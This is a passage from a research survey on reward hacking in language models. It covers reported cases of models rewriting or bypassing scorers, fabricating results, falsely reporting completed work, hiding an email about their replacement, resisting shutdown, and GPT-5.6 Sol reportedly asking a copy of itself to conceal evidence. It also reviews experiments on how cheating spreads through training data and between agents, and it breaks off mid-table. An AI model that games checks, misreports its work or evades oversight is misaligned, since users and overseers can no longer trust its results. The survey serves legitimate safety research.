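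OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. We would expect this if the update changed weights that the model uses for both kinds of prompt. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by about the same factor, whether the word first appeared in one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A habit explains the pattern better than a strategy to score well with the Nerdy grader, which would have given the model no reason to mention goblins elsewhere.

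Reusing the models' outputs probably made the habit stronger. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common in generated answers, some of those answers became SFT data, and SFT made the words more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model can therefore pick up a habit from examples generated by an earlier model that learned it through a reward.

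OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress those mentions.

### What a developer's account can establish

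Only the developer can examine the rewards, training records and user traffic behind a commercial model, so these accounts are valuable for identifying misspecified-reward exploitation, which depends on what the reward favoured as well as on what the model does. The goblin investigation found that a reward scored goblins highly, which an outsider couldn't have found out by counting the goblins in the model's output.

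It is harder to tell from a developer's account how much one reward contributed. Rolling back the GPT-4o update showed that something in it had caused the problem, but the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward. The cleanest test would compare two training runs that differ only in the reward being tested, as some of the small coding experiments did. In the goblin case, goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that removed the prompt as well as the setting that users could choose. OpenAI gave no figures from a later model trained without the faulty reward.

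Outside researchers can't check either account fully, because OpenAI didn't publish the underlying data. Companies also choose which failures to investigate and describe. The two cases make it plausible that a flawed reward can affect a widely used model, but they don't show how often this happens. They also provide no evidence that either model wanted approval or reward.

### Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking

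One might object that a sycophantic model hasn't hacked anything. People chose the agreeable answers, the reward model learned that preference, and RL trained the model to give more such answers. Shapira and colleagues come close to this view when they describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling.

However, the boat in CoastRunners also earned its points under the game's own rules, and it remains the standard example of reward hacking. Developers who collect preferences generally intend to measure helpfulness. Anthropic asked HH-RLHF annotators to choose the more helpful answer, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. Flattery is therefore misspecified-reward exploitation if the reward favours it and training makes the model flatter people more.

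The objection is weakest when people make mistakes. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgements, so an evaluator who accepted a wrong answer did not get what they wanted. The objection is stronger when someone wants reassurance and the situation calls for it. Treating such reassurance as hacking would make any kind remark suspect, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only where the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted the user's claim.

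The hardest cases involve people who recognise flattery and still prefer it. They get what they chose, so whether the flattery is reward hacking depends entirely on what the developer intended. A company that wanted only to keep people talking might regard it as a success. In that case it would not be reward hacking, though it could still be bad for the users.

Some descriptions of sycophancy also assume a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The model in the worked example agrees 98 percent of the time without pursuing approval, and Yang and colleagues found high rates in models that had not yet trained on preferences. If a model learned to flatter from pretraining or SFT alone, no reward favoured the flattery, so the model isn't exploiting a misspecified reward.

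## Cheating by released models when no reward is paid

A released model gains nothing from a good test score, because nobody uses the score to change its weights. Many released models still cheat on tests, and on some tasks they cheat in most attempts. Either they learned the tendency in training, or something about the task prompts it.

METR prefers the first explanation, that the models carried over a habit of cheating for reward. It thinks its tests are probably more like the RL environments where models learn to get high scores than the training where they learn to follow people's instructions.

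Azarbal's alternative explanation was misdirected persistence, which a model could also learn from sound rewards. METR also raised the possibility that a model might treat the task as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. If so, the model has misread the task, and clearer instructions should stop the cheating.

### What METR saw in 2025

METR's examples come mostly from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer, and o3's program searched the computer's memory of running functions for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism that let the scorer measure its running time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that the scorer would accept any output as correct. On a third, it replaced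 the scoring function with one that always reported success.

How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of mainly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

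These rates are probably underestimates. METR looked for impossibly high scores on RE-Bench, and on HCAST it used another model as a monitor to flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, both found the same two cheats, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

People rarely cheated in this way on the same tasks, although METR paid them more for better scores. METR knew of only one case. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

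To find out whether o3 understood what it was doing, METR showed it the plan it had just made for the graphics program and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour. An answer given afterwards shows only that the model can recognise a cheat when asked. But OpenAI also let METR check a sample of o3's private reasoning, which described the same exploits, so o3 had not used them by accident.

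METR then added different sentences to the prompt for one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task in the way its designer probably meant | 95% |
| A plain request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request with the term "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
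| A statement that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is only two runs, so the table can't show which wording works best or rule out a moderate effect. It does show that o3 still cheated most of the time when plainly asked not to. This is hard to explain if o3 thought cheating was part of the game, but it fits both a habit learned in training and misdirected persistence. METR notes that the Alzheimer's story was contrived enough for o3 to recognise as fake, so o3's response may be weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes were real.

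Instructions work better with other models and tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models cheated substantially less when told not to exploit a particular feature of a task, whereas METR's instructions were general. Giving models a way to withdraw also substantially reduced cheating, but neither method eliminated it.

In October 2025, METR (2025) published a collection of runs by 18 models for other researchers to study. Reviewers had found unwanted behaviour in 1,676 of the 2,690 runs they checked. This proportion doesn't measure how often the models cheat, because METR was looking for examples and had instructed the models to misbehave in some runs.

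### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Reviewers can disagree about whether a transcript shows cheating. One way to avoid this is to set a task with no honest solution and count how often models pass it. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, does this by making the tests contradict the specification. Suppose the specification is for a function that adds two numbers, but one test requires 2 and 3 to give 6. A function that follows the specification fails. To pass, the model has to write an exception for that test, change the test or bypass it in some other way, so every pass counts as a cheat.

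This makes cheating easy to count, but the situation is unusual. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, points out that such tasks measure whether a model will fabricate a solution when none exists, rather than whether it will take a shortcut when it could do the work. A model might also pass innocently, because it decides that the test is a better guide to what the user wants than the specification, and the score would not distinguish this from an attempt to cheat.

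Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues independently built a similar test in which this excuse is less plausible. They gave models programming problems with one incorrect unit test. A model had three attempts and saw the expected and actual outputs after each. It could also enter a command to withdraw if it couldn't solve the problem or noticed a mistake. A model that passed every test had therefore been explicitly invited to point out the error and had not done so.

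The suite has eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, the model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link to rate it. It could raise its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, the model decides which emails its user should read, and one email recommends replacing it with a better email assistant. There can be innocent reasons to skip a link or an email, so the researchers compared how often the model withheld the link from angry versus friendly customers, and how often it hid the email about replacing itself versus one about replacing a Slack assistant.

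In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the scoring code and saw that it checked only the format of the answers. It then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. All the frontier models tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, cheated least.

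### Comparing models with more and less RL

If cheating on tests carries over from RL, models trained with more RL should cheat more. Thaman tested 13 models on office-like tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut. Software recorded every command and file access, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. For example, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It found an index of the answers in a folder that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from there. Thaman counted this as an exploit, though some employers would call it resourceful. The benchmark's exploit rates therefore include behaviour that is less clearly wrong than rewriting a scorer.

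The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining but were trained differently afterwards. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training focused on SFT, used an exploit in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval, 0.1 to 2.6 percent). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, did so in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). The gap was similar in all four task families.

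Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of RL, because the models' entire later training differed. V3's training focused on SFT but may also have included some RL. R1-Zero also skipped the stage in which most assistants learn from examples of good answers, which could explain some of the gap. Thaman found the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where the models that seemed to rely more on RL cheated more often. Those comparisons are weaker because Thaman could check only the DeepSeek pair's training against published documentation.

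Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models in which developers had trained the second model from the first, mainly with RL for reasoning. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. DeepSeek's R1 cheated 56 percent more than V3 in this study, whereas R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's in Thaman's tests. The two studies used different tasks and compared V3 with different models, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

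The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase. Its first model had already been trained with SFT on reasoning models' answers, so the comparison started later in training. Its second model was trained with DPO as well as RL.

On average, cheating rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Training for all these models included mathematics and coding problems, so the larger increase on code fits METR's view that the behaviour carries over to tasks that resemble those in training. However, according to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the models may either have cheated in similar ways during training or have generalised from honest reasoning that earned reward. Some of the increase may also be due to greater ability, since the earlier models often got stuck on complicated tasks such as data entry before they could cheat.

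Thaman's harder versions of the tasks are relevant to the idea of persistence. They had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
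| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate went up for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually. A model that tries to do the work honestly and looks for another way when it gets stuck would behave like this. So would a model whose training had rewarded cheating, because cheating gains the most extra reward on problems the model usually fails. The pattern therefore doesn't help much in distinguishing the two causes. Researchers would need experiments in which they control what the training rewards.

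Where the models' written reasoning was available, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about efficiency. R1-Zero invented the accuracy figures for a machine-learning model and submitted them with an empty model file, explaining that it was short of time and should prioritise a valid submission. This reads like ordinary problem-solving. The explanation doesn't mention reward, but it does mention the checker, and R1-Zero had read the checking program to find out what would pass. A model can pay close attention to the checker in order to finish the task, but its written reasoning can also leave out other influences.

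The test environment also made a large difference, so a model's cheating rate in one environment may not hold in another. When Thaman hid the stray files, protected the scoring code and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models completed about as many tasks as before.

### The models of 2026

METR's next large study covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study as finding that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. The misconduct METR saw was directed at the task, and it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. According to a figure Rogero quotes from the full study, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent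 of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation for the model.

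The cheating left METR unable to say how capable the model was. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It also said the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how much cheating it observes.

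A similar problem affects tests built from real software bugs, because the fixes are often public. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from finding the published fix. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply. Looking up the fix spoils the benchmark, which is meant to measure whether a model can work it out. But a programmer at work would be sensible to do the same, so it is weaker evidence of dishonesty than tampering with a scorer would be.

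In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). By contrast, in METR's tests, o3 had readily conceded that its plan went against the user's intention. Asking models whether they cheated is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

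The most recent figures are much lower for some companies' models. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results that includes a reward-hacking benchmark for agents doing ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places among the 20 models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The Claude and Grok figures below come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

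| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these models took the same test, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too wide to dismiss as noise, and it suggests that capable agents don't have to cheat often. Rogero's survey also found no consistent link between capability and cheating. On some benchmarks more capable models generally cheat more, though some companies' models are exceptions, and on at least one benchmark more capable models cheat less.

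It is harder to say how much cheating has declined since METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because METR chose long, difficult software tasks and Gray Swan chose ordinary ones. Gray Swan also counts some behaviour that has little to do with scoring. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published rate is also an average over 25 scenarios, so it can be low even if a model cheats often in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8 percent.

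In June, METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that if later models showed much less misconduct, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already given some grounds for this worry, since in incidents inside OpenAI it had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Nothing in Gray Swan's results suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra was hiding its cheating, but a low score can't rule it out. A low rate on ordinary tasks may also not extend to other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra, a slightly earlier model, than by GPT-5.6 Sol.

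### Cheating in ordinary use

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so transcripts of real work are a useful check. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. Transluce looked for overselling, which means giving the user a false impression that work is complete or verified. It also looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening checks or reviews without permission, for example by merging code into a project's main version.

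Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed set of rules. Whenever it reported a severe violation, GPT-5.6 Sol then argued for innocence. A violation was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Inventing a result with no basis counted as severe, but honest mistakes did not.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a planned product and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions went unanswered. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It saved a document listing about a dozen decisions that other agents would treat as fixed. The user said they were confused about where the answers had come from.

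Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. For Transluce's own sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports 0.0 and 0.1 percent. The gap shows that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what. People who share their sessions publicly may not be typical either, so neither set gives a rate for all users. Transluce also advises against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

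These sessions show that the misconduct also happens outside tests and is broader than task gaming, since many of the users had set no test for the agent to pass. An agent that falsely reports success may be repeating behaviour that earned reward in training, where a grader might have believed the report. But the agent that invented its user's decisions could also have been completing a familiar kind of document, one where the decisions section is always filled in. Transluce calls the broader pattern "apparent success-seeking", a phrase it took from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The word "apparent" fits because the transcripts show a false impression of success, but not whether the agent was trying to create one.

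## Experiments in which models learn to cheat without being rewarded for it

The ideal way to find out whether rewards taught a released model to cheat would be to repeat its training without the rewards, but only the developer could do that. Outsiders can test whether a model starts cheating when nothing in the experiment rewards cheating. Since 2024, several groups have done this using, instead of rewards, examples of cheating, documents about cheating, honest answers left after every cheat had been removed, or just some text in the prompt.

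### Examples of harmless cheats

A model fine-tuned on examples of cheating unsurprisingly cheats on similar tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested how far the cheating spreads.

"School of Reward Hacks" fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the way its work would be graded. The tasks were short, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and the cheats were harmless. No grader scored the models' own outputs during this training.

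The models went on to cheat on new kinds of task. When they could choose who graded them, they preferred the less knowledgeable grader, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. For example, it encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

The models had learned something broader than the tricks in the examples, because a habit of hard-coding test outputs would not affect which grader a model chooses. But every example showed an assistant exploiting its grader, and a model could learn to imitate that kind of assistant without being rewarded for anything.

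### A few cheats among thousands of honest answers

*Countdown-Code* points out that, unlike ordinary training data, *School of Reward Hacks* consists mostly of deliberate cheats. Its own experiment reproduces one way cheats can enter training data by accident. Developers often fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), keeping only those that pass an automatic check. If the stronger model sometimes cheats to pass the check, those cheats end up in the smaller model's training data.

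The task is based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it knows how to reach, or by rewriting the checker to accept anything. The researchers also checked every answer against the original puzzle, but didn't use this second check in training.

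OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the checker, though no one had suggested this. The researchers kept the 15,599 answers that passed the editable checker. About 1.2 percent of these, roughly 190, were cheats.

After fine-tuning on this data, the smaller models still almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with RL, rewarding any answer that passed the editable check. The susceptible models started to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96 percent of the time. With more random sampling, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 85 percent.

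Two controls show how much the 190 cheats mattered. When the researchers ran RL without the fine-tuning, six of eight models never learned to cheat. These were the six they then fine-tuned on the contaminated data. They also removed every cheat from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its cheating stayed near zero, and it learned to solve about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly.

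In a further test, the researchers trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. The models started cheating sooner when the share was larger, and two of the three ended up cheating less at 5 percent than at the higher shares. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, hardly cheated even after both fine-tuning on the contaminated data and RL, so contamination of about 1 percent is enough for some models but not for all.

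RL can directly reinforce a cheat only if the model tries it, so the contaminated examples probably mattered because they raised the rate of cheating from practically never to occasionally. The reward then made cheating the usual response. *Countdown-Code* is therefore good evidence that SFT can introduce a cheat that RL amplifies, but not that a few bad examples make cheating common by themselves.

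The examples may also have influenced which cheat the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the checker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target instead. But the 7B model is more than twice the size of the 3B model, so the examples may not be the reason for the difference.

Rewards also played a part earlier. OpenAI had trained o4-mini with RL, which may have taught it to tamper with checkers, and the researchers then selected answers using a measure that could be cheated. A smaller model can inherit a cheat this way before its own training has rewarded one.

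### Documents that describe cheating but never show it

A model might also learn to cheat from reading that models like it cheat. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large collections of invented documents, one in which Claude always reward-hacks when it gets the chance and aims above all to maximise its reward, and another in which it never reward-hacks and aims to do what users intend. Both collections discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

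MacDiarmid and colleagues also used synthetic documents to tell models about cheats, but then rewarded the cheats in RL. Hu, Wright and colleagues took pretrained models with no previous RL, trained them on one of the two collections, and tested them straight away. Since a pretrained model only continues text, they put a few example conversations, none of which contained cheating, in the prompt to show it how to answer as an assistant.

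In the main test, the model received an office-style request that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Another language model then judged whether the answer cheated, using a description of what counted as cheating for that request, such as exaggerating the phone's features.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
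| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The second collection is a useful control because both collections used words related to reward hacking about equally often. The difference must therefore come from what the documents claimed about Claude. Two of the smaller models were exceptions. Model L didn't cheat more after the first collection, and Model S didn't cheat less after the second. Some of the descriptions of cheating, such as using overly complex or pretentious language, were also vague enough for an innocent answer to match.

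The documents also changed the models' written reasoning. The share of answers in which the XL model reasoned about maximising its reward rose from 0.5 percent to 7.3 percent with the first collection and to 2.2 percent with the second. The increase with the second collection may have occurred because some of its documents described following the user's intent as the best way to get reward.

Hu, Wright and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further. In one version they used RL that rewarded only the correct answer format, which was meant to leave other behaviour alone. In others they used more realistic training, either SFT on conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The effects of the cheating documents held up to different degrees:

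| Behaviour | After RL for format only | After more realistic training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating on the office-like tasks | Increased | Slight increases, some possibly due to chance |
| Reasoning about maximising reward | Increased | Still increased, but by less than 1 point in most versions |
| Agreeing with the user's politics | Increased | Mixed, with no significant effect after SFT on the production data |
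| Deceiving the user | Increased | Increase gone, apart from slightly more deceptive reasoning in one version |
| Trying to overwrite the test function | 0.09% of answers, against 0.02% without the documents | Zero, or too close to zero to tell apart |

The worst effects therefore disappeared, and the remaining ones were weak. These tended to be larger after RL than after SFT. The researchers suggest this is because SFT trains a model on text from other sources, whereas RL trains it on its own answers, which the documents have already influenced. They also expect that using both in sequence, as companies do, would remove more of the effect.

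However, an effect that has disappeared from a model's behaviour can still influence later training. In a further experiment, the researchers took models, some of which had read the cheating documents, and fine-tuned them all to be helpful. Afterwards, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then trained them using RL with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and cheats. All the models cheated more, but those that had read the documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. *Shallow Beliefs* found something similar with its documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. In RL that rewarded cheating, a model that had read them learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 steps. Those documents also described the particular cheats, so the model was told how to cheat as well as encouraged to do it.

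Ordinary pretraining data contains far less about reward hacking than these experiments used. The cheating documents alone came to about 150 million tokens, and the models were trained on all of them three times at the end of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal conditions by pretraining models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The scores cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't show how much such text affects cheating on tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* also cites work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar training often disappeared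 after later training.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A developer can try to remove every cheat from the training data. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, but their model still cheated more after training.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems. For each problem, one of the tests in the prompt was incorrect. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special treatment for the incorrect ones, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. The model then cheated in 28 percent of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. A language model did most of the judging, but Azarbal checked by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed.

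They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers in two ways. When they kept the instruction to cheat in the training prompts, the model cheated less afterwards, as expected. When they deleted the instruction but left the answers unchanged, the model cheated more than it had before training, even on new problems of the same kind.

The answers contained reasoning as well as code, and the filter had judged only the code. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered writing a workaround, and then wrote correct code. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in half of the 146 examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. Such thoughts are a natural response to the instruction, but a model trained on them without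 the instruction in the prompt learns to have them unprompted.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase cheating. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10 percent of its answers and cheats in half of those, so it cheats 5 percent of the time. After training on the filtered answers, it thinks about the tests in 50 percent of its answers but cheats in only a fifth of those, because it has learned from the honest endings. It now cheats 10 percent of the time. A model that originally thought about the tests in 90 percent of its answers, and cheated in half of those, would go from 45 percent to 10 percent if training brought it to the same rates.

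The results for other models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction deleted. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot before it, cheated less. Every model cheated more when trained with the instruction deleted than when trained with it kept.

This comparison also helps to rule out subliminal learning as the explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when they seem unrelated to that trait. This works best between copies of the same model, so it can't easily account for an effect that also appears in different models. It may still explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers.

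Readers of the post suggested a more direct test, training on the code alone. If the reasoning is responsible, most of the effect should vanish. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. Another reader suspected that the filter had removed the problems where cheating comes most naturally, leaving those on which the model at most talked about cheating. Choosing from ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because most problems then yield at least one honest answer.

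Whether this training counts as RL depends on how broadly one uses the term. The model wrote the answers, a judge scored them, and the scores determined which ones the model learned from. If an honest answer scores 1 and a cheat scores 0, and no average is subtracted, the policy-gradient rule for a prompt x and an answer y becomes

average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y that the model writes to x.

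Cheats drop out because R is zero. For the answers that remain, the rule just makes each of them more likely, which is what SFT does. So fine-tuning a model on its own approved answers amounts to a simple form of RL, and the version that kept the instruction fits this description fairly well. The other version changes the prompt:

average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y that the model writes to x plus the instruction to cheat.

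The model now becomes more likely to give answers it would seldom have written in response to x alone. This update is no longer the one that increases its expected reward on x, so "SFT on filtered answers" describes the training better. Under either description, no cheating answer earned any reward.

Turner, who supervised the project, had suggested that perfect labels might not prevent cheating, and he sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One commenter accepted that training had strengthened the written reasoning but doubted that this was strong evidence about the computations inside the model. The update strengthens whatever makes the same words more likely, which need not be the process that first produced them. In this experiment the two processes can't have been quite the same, because the model first produced the words in response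 to an instruction that was missing in training.

Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. They worry more broadly that other kinds of training might also lead a model to think about cheating more often, however well the grader detects actual cheats.

### Cheating that comes from the prompt alone

The experiments described so far all changed the model's weights. In 2024, two groups studied models whose weights stayed fixed while only the text in their context changed.

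In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model revise college application essays while another copy gave it comments and scores. Each essay went through five rounds of revision. People with a background in the humanities graded all the versions using the same criteria, without seeing the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. A third copy of the model, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the exchange between writer and judge, not just from using a model as the judge. The gap was clear when the writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they had not. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human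 scores were still rising at the end.

The writer received the scores as text, and they had no effect on its weights. Repeated revision still pushed the essays towards what the judge scored highly, much as RL pushes a model's answers towards what a reward model scores highly. This is milder than rewriting a checker, since nothing suggests that the writer was trying to evade the criteria. In separate work the same year, Alexander Pan and others had models revise tweets to get more engagement. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. Pan and colleagues regard the toxicity as a harmful side effect, not as reward hacking in the usual sense.

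Agents now often read each other's work, so cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

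Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions, where any code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The agents' own teammates seem to have written these records, so cheats would appear most often on problems where cheating was easy or tempting, and the next agent faced the same problem. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the cheats. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats were in the record:

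| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
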